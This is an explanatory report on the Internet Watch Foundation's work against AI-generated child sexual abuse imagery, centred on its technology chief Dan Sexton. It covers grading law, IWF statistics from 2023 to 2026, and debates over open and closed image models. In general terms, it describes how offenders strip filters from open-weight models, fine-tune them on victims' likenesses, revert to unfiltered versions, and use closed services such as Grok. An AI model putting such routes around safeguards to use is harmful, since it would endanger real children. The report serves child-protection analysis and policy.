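# Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation on AI-generated child abuse imagery

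## Dan Sexton and the Internet Watch Foundation

Dan Sexton has been chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) since February 2021. The IWF is a British charity that searches the internet for images and videos of child sexual abuse and tries to get them taken down. From 2023 Sexton became one of its main public voices on a newer kind of abuse imagery that the IWF calls AI CSAM, meaning child sexual abuse material generated or edited with artificial intelligence.

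According to the Internet Watch Foundation's profile *Dan Sexton*, he has worked in information technology for over 20 years, in local government, universities and commercial software. His last post before the IWF was head of Information and Computing Services at the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering. He has a degree in Media, Culture and Society and a master's in computer science. He told the technology news site Tech Monitor in late 2021 that he started his career on an IT helpdesk, "asking people to turn their computers off and on again".

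Sexton is responsible for IT, cybersecurity and software at the IWF. His developers build the tools that the charity's analysts use, including IntelliGrade, a system for grading images. Security takes up much of the job because very few organisations have permission to store and copy child abuse imagery. In 2021 the IWF kept the most sensitive material on its own premises, on a network with no outside connection.

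He also runs the compliance and quality assurance team, which checks whether the IWF's image assessments are accurate and consistent. The figures he cites in public are based on those assessments.

### What the IWF is

The IWF, founded in 1996, is not a police force or a regulator, and its staff need legal cover to do their work. English judges have held that downloading an indecent image of a child counts as the crime of "making" one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that this ruling applied even to police officers who copied a suspect's disk. Parliament therefore added a defence, in a 2003 Act, for people who have to copy such images to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A memorandum between the Crown Prosecution Service and the National Police Chiefs' Council gives the IWF its recognised status under that Act. Because of these legal limits,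 almost nobody outside the IWF can look at the images to check its grading, so journalists and most academics have to take it on trust.

Technology companies, government, global funders and the public pay for the Internet Watch Foundation's work, according to its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). The Charity Commission's *INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION* entry shows income of £6.95 million for the year to March 2024. Of that, £6.27 million was listed under "charitable activities", which covers fees for services and can include grants. The Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION* shows that income rose to £7.05 million the following year, including about £526,000 in government grants and £172,000 in donations. Nominet, which manages .uk domain names, funds particular technical projects.

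Companies that join the IWF as members get access to its data and blocking services. So it has customers as well as donors.

The IWF's remit covers the publicly accessible internet, including the dark web (sites that people can reach only with special software). It does not cover peer-to-peer networks, end-to-end encrypted chats or most material behind a payment barrier. The police handle those. IWF figures therefore leave out images that someone makes on his own computer and never posts, or shares only in an encrypted chat, unless they surface somewhere public.

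### One report through the hotline

When a member of the public reports a web page to the IWF's hotline, one of its 17 analysts opens the page and looks at it. The hotline also takes reports from children about images of themselves, and its analysts run their own searches. All of these go through the same system. Software can flag known images, but a person still makes the assessment.

The analyst has to decide whether anything on the page is criminal under UK law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and indecent *pseudo-photographs*, which are images, including computer-made ones, that appear to be photographs. An indecent pseudo-photograph is covered if it appears to show a child, even if that child doesn't exist. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers *prohibited images*, which are non-photographic, such as drawings, cartoons, and computer graphics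 that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

AI CSAM can fall under either statute, depending on how realistic it looks. A prosecutor using the 1978 Act does not have to prove whether software made the image, which is a hard forensic question, but an analyst still has to judge whether the image is realistic enough. The IWF's analysts reported in 2023 that this made AI images harder to grade than ordinary ones, and that they often asked colleagues for a second opinion.

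How an AI image is classified matters because the 2009 Act, which covers non-photographic images, sets more criteria and carries a shorter sentence. The classification may also determine whether the IWF can act. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Chief Technical Officer* role brief, which advertised Sexton's job in late 2020, described the charity's remit as abuse imagery hosted anywhere in the world, but non-photographic images only when hosted in the UK. Over 99% of what the IWF found in 2025 was hosted abroad, according to its *How we assess & remove content*. If the 2020 wording still holds, the IWF can act almost anywhere on an AI image that an analyst judges to be a pseudo-photograph, but it can't act on most that look like cartoons.

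An image that is criminal under either law is *actionable*, meaning that the IWF can seek its removal. Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs then get a grade of severity, which comes from the guidelines that English judges use in sentencing:

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| A | Penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism |
| B | Non-penetrative sexual activity |
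| C | Other indecent images |

A separate group of 14 assessors grades images in detail. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* says that for a single image, the assessor records the worst activity shown and the age and sex of each child. For a video, the assessor records only the severity and a few markers, such as whether AI made it, because watching closely enough to log every child would harm the staff. Some material disturbs assessors but is not criminal. Since October 2025 the IWF has graded some of this material as "exploitative", a class it introduced for internal use. The class covers sexualised pictures that do not meet the legal threshold and images where the person's age is uncertain.

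Once the assessment is in IntelliGrade, the system computes a *hash*, a short code that identifies the file. Other companies can compare hashes to recognise a copy of the image without anyone having to view it again.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) tags images that look AI-made, mainly for the police, who might otherwise spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist. But analysts judge this by eye, and the IWF conceded in 2023 that its trained staff could not tell the most convincing AI images from photographs, so some AI images have probably gone into the records without a tag.

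To get a page removed, analysts trace the server that holds it, using at least three methods. If the server is in the UK, they check with the police that no investigation is under way and send the host a notice, which it must obey. The page often disappears within hours. Most cases go through INHOPE, a network of national hotlines, and the hotline in the host's country takes over. For American servers, the IWF alerts the hosting company at the same time as the US hotline. Where a country has no hotline, the report goes through Britain's National Crime Agency and then Interpol to the local police. If the page is still up after an agreed period, the IWF contacts the foreign host itself, but it can only ask for removal. Countries also differ on whether computer-made images are illegal, which can make AI CSAM slower to remove than photographs of abuse.

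The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports for that year, covering all child sexual abuse material, of which AI CSAM is one part. One report can lead to a single picture or to thousands, so the figure doesn't show how many images there were.

### Base models, fine-tuning, open and closed

An AI image generator is a program trained on a very large set of captioned pictures to produce new pictures from a written description. The general-purpose version that a developer releases is the *base model*. People who have its files can train it further on a smaller set of pictures so that it specialises in a style, a subject or one person's likeness. This is called *fine-tuning*. The developer decides who gets the files. With a *closed model*, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, users send requests to the developer's own service, and the developer can refuse them. With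 an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the files, run them at home and alter them, and the developer no longer sees how the model is used. Sexton and the IWF usually call these models "open source".

### Sexton as a witness

The duties in the 2020 role brief included giving media interviews, helping to shape policy and explaining technology in plain English. The brief also included a warning that candidates would have to view criminal images. Sexton told Tech Monitor that one of the most enjoyable parts of the job had been advising the IWF's leaders and board and talking to partners in government and industry. He said many people in the field are "very policy-focused" and that a voice with some technical experience had been welcome.

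Looking back on 2022 in *Harnessing innovative tech to advance our mission*, Sexton named the metaverse, cryptocurrencies and stronger encryption among the developments changing the field, but did not mention image generators. A year later, in *Our CTO*, he wrote that arguably no technology could have as big an effect on the IWF's work as AI, and that its misuse was "not a problem for tomorrow but one that is happening right now".

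On 27 March 2025, Sexton gave evidence to the MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill and welcomed its proposals on AI CSAM, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool* (2025). That September he was a witness at the House of Lords hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Online Safety Act* (2025). He has also written about bringing child-safety concerns to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet; the article is on RIPE Labs' *Dan Sexton* author page.

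Readers can largely rely on Sexton for what the analysts find and how the systems work. His department builds those systems, and few people anywhere have both the legal permission to handle this evidence and the training to explain the software. The quality assurance team is also a real check, since the IWF deliberately puts it under a different director from the rest of the hotline. But going by his profile, that director appears to be Sexton, so the check is internal and overseen by the person who presents the results.

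Sexton's views on remedies call for more caution, because the IWF campaigns for rules and sells some of the tools that companies use to meet them. He wrote in *Our CTO* that he hoped the Online Safety Act would put "proven technical interventions" for blocking known imagery on every high-risk service. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, under rules that the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes as shaped by IWF evidence. A hash list is one of the services that the IWF supplies to its members. The 2020 brief for the new technology chief's role included identifying "potential markets" for such services, and the charity's chair wrote in the IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* for 2024–25 that she expected membership to grow. The same may soon apply to AI developers. In the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026*, its chief executive,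 Kerry Smith, asks governments to set standards for them and offers the IWF as an independent auditor of their models.

None of this makes the advice wrong. A charity that thinks hash matching protects children would naturally both supply it and lobby for it. Its funding also gives the charity a reason to ask less of companies, because some of the money comes from the companies Sexton wants to do more, and as of 2020 the members elected three of its eleven trustees. Still, his claims that a measure works, or that a developer could easily adopt it, need independent evidence.

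News reports often don't distinguish Sexton's statements from those in the IWF's written reports or those of its chief executives. The IWF has had three chief executives since 2023: Susie Hargreaves, then Derek Ray-Hill as interim, then Smith from August 2025. The statements are mostly similar, but the more sweeping language is not always Sexton's.

### His present post

In June 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Executive Team* page still listed Sexton as chief technology officer. In November the charity advertised for a chief technology and product officer, which it called a new executive role. The appointee will report to the chief executive, lead the heads of IT and software, and contribute to policy on AI regulation. The advertisement, *Chief Technology & Product Officer*, does not mention Sexton. As of early December 2026 there is no public announcement that he has left or is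 changing jobs, and the vacancy alone is not evidence that he will.

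## What the foundation counted from 2023 to 2026, and whom the images harm

In October 2023 Sexton said that AI CSAM was already causing harm and that the amount of it was exploding. The IWF then had good evidence for the first claim but not much for the second, because it had studied this material closely only once. It has published many more counts since, but they use different units, and its growth figures for 2025 alone range from 14% to more than 26,000%.

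### The first cases

IWF analysts first saw AI CSAM in spring 2023. In October of that year, Susie Hargreaves, then the chief executive, wrote that the early images had obvious technical faults, but that the imagery had become lifelike within half a year.

Very little of this material came in through the hotline's ordinary work. By October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation had logged between 93 and 104 reports with AI-made content, legal or not. It couldn't give an exact number because some pages disappeared before anyone checked them by hand. Analysts found criminal material in 24 of those reports, and in 15 it included AI CSAM. By comparison, the charity found abuse imagery of all kinds on over 255,000 web pages in 2022.

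The true number was probably higher than 15, partly because analysts may have mistaken some AI images for photographs. The IWF also sends its searchers where they expect to find the most photographic abuse imagery, and in 2023 most of those places were not where people shared AI images. A count of reports also doesn't show how many images each report contained, and the IWF found that people were more likely to post AI CSAM in bulk than almost any other kind of abuse imagery.

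### One forum in September 2023

For its October 2023 report, the IWF collected all 20,254 AI-made images posted during September on one dark web forum where people share child abuse imagery. Staff set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts assessed the other 11,108 in a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds an image.

The analysts judged 2,978 of the images to be criminal, 2,562 as pseudo-photographs and 416 as prohibited images. That is 27% of the images assessed and about 15% of those posted, so most of the 20,254 AI images on the abuse forum were legal in Britain. More than half of the images the analysts rejected showed children but no sexual activity. The IWF thought police would probably record most of these as borderline, but it had no power to act on them itself.

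The IWF acknowledged that its study covered only one forum, whose users leaned towards milder imagery and images of girls, and that a few prolific posters had supplied many of the images. A study of a forum whose users had different preferences might have given quite different results.

The severity figures were close to those for abuse imagery in general. Category A made up 22% of the criminal pseudo-photographs and Category C made up 56%, compared with 20% and 54% of everything the IWF had graded in 2022. The study didn't support suggestions that AI imagery tended towards the most extreme abuse and the youngest children, though the forum users' preference for milder material may be part of the reason.

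Sexton had good evidence for saying that the harm was happening now. Users of one site had posted nearly 3,000 criminal images in a month, and its threads about AI CSAM had 261,920 views. But a study of one month can't show growth. The best evidence for an explosion was indirect. Several long-standing forums had added AI sections that year, and those sections were getting more popular. AI CSAM was still a small part of what people posted on those forums.

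### The return to the forum in 2024

The IWF returned to the same forum in spring 2024 and reported in July that it had found over 3,500 new criminal AI images, with a larger share in Category A than before. If the two studies are comparable, the number had grown by roughly a fifth in about half a year. This is the closest the IWF has come to repeating a measurement in the same place. But a few prolific posters could have caused the whole difference by joining, leaving or posting more than usual that month.

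The IWF also dates the first realistic AI videos on the dark web to 2024. No public comment by Sexton on the July update was found.

### Why the growth figures differ

The IWF's *Harm without limits*, published in March 2026, gives a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse for 2025. This was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 over the same period, an increase of about 26,400%.

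Both figures are correct, but they also imply that the number of AI still images the IWF confirmed fell by about a third in 2025, assuming that it counted the same way in both years. The IWF has not publicised this fall. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 stills for 2025, and videos make up the rest of the 8,029 total. If that total was 14% higher than the year before, the 2024 total was about 7,040, and all but 13 of those were stills.

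Other growth figures are for reports or web pages. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is about reports in which the IWF found realistic AI CSAM. The Japan Times gave the number of web pages for the first half of 2025.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports with realistic AI CSAM | 193 (2024) | 491 (2025) | +154% |
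| Web pages with AI CSAM | 42 (first half of 2024) | 210 (first half of 2025) | +400% |
| AI videos | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) | +26,385% |
| AI still images | about 7,030 (2024, inferred) | 4,586 (2025) | about −35% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (2024, inferred) | 8,029 (2025) | +14% |

One report can lead to any number of files, so the number of reports can rise sharply while the number of files barely changes. If all the files in the table came from the reports in the table, the average report led to about 36 files in 2024 and about 16 in 2025. AI CSAM was turning up in more places, with fewer files in each. The number of places probably matters more to someone running a website, while the number of files is a better measure of the analysts' workload.

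The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the rise in actionable AI reports from 2023 to 2024 at 380%. This can't be compared with the 14%, which is the change in files, not reports, a year later.

The percentage rise in videos is so large mainly because the IWF found only 13 in 2024. If it had found 26, the same 3,443 would have been a rise of about 13,000%. The plain count is more informative, because it shows that the IWF went from seeing almost no realistic AI videos to thousands in a year. No plausible change in how its analysts work could account for all of that increase.

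The videos are also more severe than the stills. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, against 43% of other criminal videos that year. Among stills, 23% of AI images and 15% of the others were Category A. That 23% is almost the same as the 22% from the 2023 forum study, so most of the evidence that AI CSAM has become more extreme comes from video. Even for video, the trend within 2025 is unclear. The Japan Times reported that 1,006 of the 1,286 AI videos from the first half of the year, or 78%, were Category A. The share in the second half must have been about 57% to bring the full-year figure down to 65%.

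When the video figures came out, the present chief executive, Kerry Smith, not Sexton, said that criminals could now have their own "child sexual abuse machines". The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), which includes her statement, gives the number of videos as 3,440 instead of 3,443. The IWF revises its totals slightly between releases, and differences this small don't matter.

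Only about 1% of the 449,298 images of child sexual abuse that the IWF confirmed in 2025 were AI-made. Girls appear in 97% of the AI images, but makers often produce large sets showing the same child, so the figures for age and sex are counts of depictions, not of different children.

### The first half of 2026

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. The IWF's annual data gives 4,586 for 2025. There is no public explanation for the difference, but the rise is about 40% with either figure.

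The 40% increase understates the change because it compares half a year with a full one. The IWF averaged about 2,250 images per six months in 2025, and was finding them nearly three times as fast in 2026. The new figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of British press coverage. So after a fall in 2025, the IWF was finding stills at a higher rate in 2026 than in 2024.

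Sexton's word "exploding" is therefore accurate for video since 2025 and for stills in 2026, but not for stills in 2025. In October 2023, nobody had the data to tell whether it applied.

### What more searching does to a count

The figures above are counts of what the IWF found, which depends on how much AI CSAM exists and on where its analysts look and for how long. In 2023, for example, six months of ordinary hotline work produced 15 reports with AI CSAM. Then a dozen analysts spent less than a week on one forum and confirmed 2,978 images, though the amount of AI CSAM on the internet had not jumped that week.

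The IWF itself wrote in the October 2023 report that its hotline might in future search harder for AI CSAM, which would raise its figures but leave less time for the places where it knew it would find photographs of abuse. An outsider can't easily tell how much harder the hotline has searched since. A rise in the annual count could come from more imagery, more searching, or one large batch on a site that analysts hadn't visited before.

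Analysts can also mistake AI images for photographs. They used to spot AI images partly by their glossy look, but in 2025 they found that many were as grainy and badly lit as an ordinary snapshot. As the imagery improves, they are likely to record more of it as photographs.

To measure growth properly, the IWF would have to search the same places with the same effort every year and publish the hours spent searching with the results. It gave the hours in 2023. The IWF's (2026) annual report for 2025 is better in another way because it separates reports, web addresses, images, videos and data about children.

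### Whom the images harm

Sexton rejects the idea that AI CSAM is victimless, because it can show real, recognisable children. Offenders use AI to make new images of children who have already been abused, and they can also turn an ordinary photograph of any child into abuse imagery.

The IWF has plenty of evidence for the first reason. Its analysts have looked at some of these children's images for years and know their faces. Smith wrote in the March 2026 report that analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never took place. In December 2025 the IWF found 202 fine-tuned models on offer in one dark web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims, child actors and young sports stars. Offenders can build these from open-weight models without any developer seeing what they do. The IWF also found subscription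 sites that let customers generate images from such models. New images of a survivor can therefore keep appearing after the abuse has ended and the offender has been arrested.

Offenders have also misused ordinary photographs. The IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers as AI-manipulated images of children* (2026) describes a gang that copied pupils' pictures from a British school's website, made more than 100 sexual images from them and tried to blackmail the school. Children are also reporting more suspected fakes through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images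 may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

The objection is that neither reason covers an image of a child who doesn't exist, because nobody abused a child to make it and no child will find her own face in it. Some people also argue that such images could do good by giving offenders a substitute for photographs of abuse. IWF researchers often saw versions of this argument on the forums they studied. The argument suits the people making it, but that doesn't show that it's wrong.

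One reply is that the model was trained on real pictures, even if the child in the image is invented. The IWF says that offenders routinely train these models on existing abuse images, and a victim's pictures can be used to train a model whose output looks nothing like her. This wrongs the victim, but it doesn't apply to every image, because a general-purpose model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex and may not have needed any abuse images in its training.

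Another reply is that viewing the images may lead people to seek contact with children. Hargreaves cited a survey by the Finnish charity Protect Children of people who had viewed child abuse imagery. In it, 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said that they had gone on to seek it. But the survey covered abuse imagery in general and can't establish whether viewing it caused people to seek contact. Someone already inclined to approach children may also be more inclined to look at the images. On AI CSAM in particular, the IWF had only anecdotes in 2023, and it admitted that solid knowledge of how people move from one kind of offending to another was "elusive".

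The evidence against the substitution argument is somewhat better. Vicky Young, who runs Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children, reported in January 2026 that 91% of callers who had accessed AI images had also seen abuse images made without AI. So for most of these callers, AI images had not replaced the others. But people who ring a helpline are an unusual group, and the figure doesn't show which kind of image they saw first.

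Young separates altered abuse images, altered ordinary photographs and wholly synthetic images. The strongest reply is probably that people looking at a realistic picture, including police officers, usually can't tell which kind it is. A rule that allowed only wholly synthetic images would be almost unenforceable, and it would give people with photographs of abuse an obvious defence.

British law covers realistic images whether or not the child exists, but American federal law draws more of a distinction. According to the IWF's March 2026 report, American prosecutors can use the child abuse imagery laws when AI CSAM depicts a real child but have to rely on obscenity law when it is wholly synthetic, and a district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession.

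Sexton's two reasons are enough to make the case against the images they cover, without any theory of how viewing affects people. The case against wholly synthetic images is more indirect, and the IWF's reports and Young make it more fully than he does. It would help to know how many images are of each kind, but the IWF's headline totals combine them.

### The advice to parents

On 3 July 2026 the IWF and the National Crime Agency published *Stopping AI Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a guide for parents and carers. They suggest making social media accounts private or sharing pictures only with a group of close friends. The Irish Examiner's *Parents advised not to post children's images online to combat AI manipulation* adds that parents should look through their accounts for old pictures and revisit any permission they gave a school or sports club before AI made this kind of manipulation possible.

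Both organisations stressed that they weren't telling parents how to behave. Smith said the IWF didn't want to stop people sharing pictures with those they love and trust. Sexton was blunter about putting children's pictures online. Bridgehead Communications, which tracks quotations in the British press, quotes him as saying "I would be very cautious", because "there is no protection", a remark from The Guardian's *UK parents warned over posting images of children amid AI sexual abuse* (2026).

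That is a roughly accurate description of what happens to a public photograph. Services such as Report Remove can help block a fake once it exists, but nothing stops a stranger from copying the picture and altering it on his own computer. A private account keeps out most strangers, but it doesn't help if a classmate already has the picture or a school has put it on its website.

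## Open image models and the demands on their developers

In September 2023, Sexton told The Guardian that the IWF believed offenders were making AI CSAM with open-source software that they had downloaded, run on their own computers and modified. He called this "a much harder problem to fix". SACPA reprinted the article, *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content* (2023).

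A month later, he compared these models with closed ones. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet*, report his view that companies with full control over their models, such as OpenAI with DALL-E, appeared to have been more successful at blocking misuse. The article gives no figures for this.

The open model mentioned most often is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI launched in summer 2022. In the Guardian interview, Sexton said only that offenders had discussed it. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, called its older, unfiltered versions "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for people making explicit content involving children.

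The Internet Watch Foundation also concluded in October 2023 that offenders overwhelmingly favoured open-source tools. Its evidence came largely from forums where people swap models and advice. Someone who quietly misused a closed service would have had less reason to post there, so the foundation may have overestimated the preference for open-source tools.

### What a developer gives up on release

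Besides refusing requests, the developer of a closed model can check each picture before sending it, close a user's account, and fix a weakness for all users at once. A developer can do none of this for a model that someone has downloaded. The user can remove any filter that came with the files, and the developer can't recall the copy.

Fine-tuning makes this worse because anyone with a model's files can train it further on sexual material, even if the developer kept such material out of the original training data. Sexton said of the software offenders had modified, "it's been taught how to create it".

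Sexton told the Associated Press, "You can't regulate what people are doing on their computers, in their bedrooms." Taken literally, that's wrong, because producing AI CSAM at home is already a crime under British law. He presumably meant that nobody can see it happening. He then asked how to stop people from using openly available software this way, but the article reports no answer from him.

Stability AI replied that it "strictly prohibits any misuse for illegal or immoral purposes" and supports the police in pursuing people who misuse its products. It also added filters to later versions, and its licence bans illegal uses. But a licence won't deter someone already risking prison, and people could still get the older, unfiltered versions in October 2023. The IWF's recommendations that month included a ban on abuse imagery in AI companies' terms and conditions. Stability AI already had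 such a ban, which suggests that this was one of the weaker recommendations.

### Whether open release caused the growth

Sexton told the Associated Press about an "explosion of content" and told The Guardian that the content came from open-source software. He is sometimes credited with saying that production exploded once developers open-sourced their models, but we found no interview in which he says this. The attributed remark may combine his two statements.

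The dates fit the causal claim. Stable Diffusion came out in summer 2022, and by March 2023 the IWF had found that a guide to making AI CSAM was circulating widely on dark web forums. Its analysts saw their first AI images that spring. Over five weeks that summer, they investigated 29 reports of web pages with suspected AI imagery and confirmed AI CSAM in seven.

However, the IWF only began monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its March 2026 report. It has no count from before the release and could easily have missed earlier images. Several other image generators, some of them closed, also came out in 2022 and introduced the public to making pictures from text.

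The later counts don't settle the question either. Open models remained available throughout, yet the number of AI stills the IWF found fell in 2025 and rose sharply in 2026, so something else must also affect the counts. The IWF's published totals don't separate files by the kind of model that produced them.

Offenders' choices between versions of the same model provide better evidence. The developer of one popular open base model left adult pornography out of the training data for its later versions. The IWF found that this didn't completely prevent people from making pornography with them, but made users more likely to go back to the earlier versions, including for AI CSAM. If the developer had kept the model closed, it could have withdrawn the earlier versions.

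So open release probably made a new kind of production possible, in which an offender can make unlimited images in private with a model adapted to a particular child. How much of the growth open release caused is unknown. The comparison of versions also suggests that both what a developer puts into a model before release and whether it releases the files matter.

### The case for open models, and the failures of closed ones

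Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI, told The Guardian that open-source AI keeps "a handful of very large corporates" from controlling a powerful technology. He accepted that some people would misuse it, but thought open software could also be part of the solution because others can adapt it.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that closed systems lack transparency and may damage competition, but that nobody can reverse the release of an open one.

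Transparency matters for child protection too, because researchers can search a public training set for abuse imagery, as Thiel's team did in 2023. They can't search a set that a company keeps secret, so a closed model may have been trained on such imagery without anyone outside the company knowing.

Closed services are supposed to be better at preventing abuse imagery, but they also fail. In January 2026 the IWF reported that its analysts had found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI. The IWF said the images appeared to come from Grok, but the attribution rests partly on the users' word. Ngaire Alexander, the head of the IWF's hotline, made its public comments on the case, and no comment by Sexton was found.

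xAI runs Grok's image tool itself, so it had the control that Sexton said closed developers have, and it hadn't used it well enough. It did still have that control, though. Later that month, after an international outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, it restricted what the tool would do with photographs of real people. Stability AI couldn't do that to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

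The IWF has also found AI CSAM on chatbot services that anyone can reach through an ordinary browser. An operator can put an open-weight model behind a website and leave out the safeguards, so a model isn't safe just because users can't download it. Sexton's comparison holds for developers who try to prevent misuse, but some don't try very hard.

### Who is asking for what

Sexton's own demands are fairly general. In *Our CTO*, he wrote that regulation and safety by design "would help prevent the creation of the unlawful imagery in the first place". Safety by design means building protections into a product before release. In a December 2023 podcast, he and Rebecca Portnoff, head of data science at the child-safety organisation Thorn, also discussed what should be done. The IWF announced the podcast in *AI* (2023).

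The detailed demands for checks on training data, compulsory testing, a review before open release and the removal of models from search results come from the IWF's reports and briefings. No statement was found in which Sexton himself makes these demands, though as the IWF's technology chief he very likely agrees with them.

### Cleaner training data

Many developers trained their image models on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web. Stable Diffusion was one of these models, and Stability AI helped pay for the dataset, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that the list included links to child sexual abuse imagery.

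Thiel, who led the study, explained the method in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team started in September with the entries most likely to be abuse imagery, judging by keywords and the dataset's own classifications. They then used the confirmed cases to improve the search. They had to check hundreds of thousands of images through a service that by default accepted about five queries a second. The team confirmed over 1,000 abuse images, but the true number was probably higher because they had looked only where they expected to find them.

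Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures possessed abuse imagery, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it. That is reason enough to clean a dataset, since cleaning keeps pictures of a child's abuse out of a commercial product and out of the developer's possession.

It would do much less to stop a model from producing new AI CSAM. A thousand images in five billion is one in five million, and no one has shown how much they contributed to what the models can do. A model can combine what it has learned about children and about sex, so a developer would also have to remove either adult pornography or pictures of children. Removing either would make the model worse at some lawful tasks.

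In 2023 the IWF asked for a wider remit so that it could inspect training sets. In March 2026 it proposed that developers use its list of over three million hashes, along with its lists of web addresses, to keep known abuse imagery out of training sets. This would work only for images already found and hashed, and it can't change models that are already public. The organisation behind LAION-5B took the dataset offline and issued a cleaned version in 2024, but models trained on the original were already on people's computers.

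### Testing and review before release

The IWF wants testing to be compulsory before any AI system goes on the market. In a March 2026 briefing, it welcomed the British government's decision to permit testing but added that this "is not the same as requiring" risk assessments and tests.

A developer that tests its safeguards by asking its own model for abuse imagery may commit the crime of making such imagery if the safeguards fail. A lawful way to test would let developers find these failures before offenders do. For a closed model, testing would remain useful after release because the developer can still fix whatever the testers find.

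The IWF says tests should ensure that systems "cannot be adapted" to generate CSAM, which is an extremely demanding standard for an open model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a test of the original files can't cover everything people may later train it to do. Read literally, the demand would probably rule out the open release of most capable image models. The IWF doesn't say it wants this, and a weaker standard, such as showing that misuse would take considerable effort, would be easier to defend.

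In October 2023 the IWF separately asked for regulators to oversee models before developers make them open source. This is a sensible time to intervene because it is the developer's last chance to control the model. A regulator could require filtered training data or a period as a closed service first. It could also refuse the release, though this would disadvantage the researchers and small companies that Rogoyski had in mind.

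Such a review could affect only future models, though, and a British regulator has little power over a developer that publishes its files abroad. Whether a review would reduce AI CSAM depends partly on how much better the next open models are than the ones offenders already have. The large increase in AI video suggests that improvements matter a lot, so a review could still be useful.

### Removing abusive models from search results

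The IWF also asked search companies in 2023 to stop listing links to fine-tuned models with a known connection to AI CSAM. This could stop someone with little technical knowledge from finding these models through an ordinary search. It wouldn't restrict general-purpose models, and people with lawful uses would lose almost nothing.

The IWF has found an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, according to the Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Removing such a page from search results is worthwhile, but the page stays up, and ordinary search engines don't cover the dark web forums where offenders also share these models. The model files are small and work offline, so people can pass them on privately after a site has deleted them.

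### Safety by design

This is the only demand that both Sexton and the IWF clearly make, and it includes most of the others. In its briefing, the IWF asks for built-in protections that make abuse technically harder, and for developers to have strong moderation policies and detection technology. Kerry Smith wrote in the March 2026 report that some companies had put market share and users' attention ahead of such measures.

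The phrase means different things for the two kinds of model. The developer of a closed service can build in checks on requests and pictures, and keep improving them for as long as the service runs. In an open model, the only protection likely to last is what the developer leaves out during training, and it lasts only until somebody fine-tunes the model.

The IWF cites a survey of 2,204 British adults in which more than four in five wanted the government to regulate AI so that it is safe by design. Few people seem likely to oppose that, but the result doesn't show how many would still agree if such regulation meant an end to free, downloadable image models.

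### What British law now covers

In 2023 it was legal in Britain to possess a model that someone had fine-tuned to make AI CSAM, though the images themselves were illegal. The IWF thought it might be possible to act against such a model if it came with criminal sample images or, less certainly, if supplying it counted as encouraging a crime. The IWF wasn't sure how to write an offence, partly because it's hard to prove what someone trained a model on.

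Parliament avoided this problem in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* by basing the new offence on a tool's purpose, not its training data. It will be a crime to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. There are defences for people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had, and for work such as preventing crime.

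The offence also addresses part of the problem that remains after de-indexing. A website that unknowingly stores such a model for a user is protected only if it removes the model promptly once it knows. A company's directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it.

The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse, so it places no new duty on a developer whose general-purpose model is later misused by others. An offender who uses an unmodified model doesn't commit this offence either, although making the images is still a crime.

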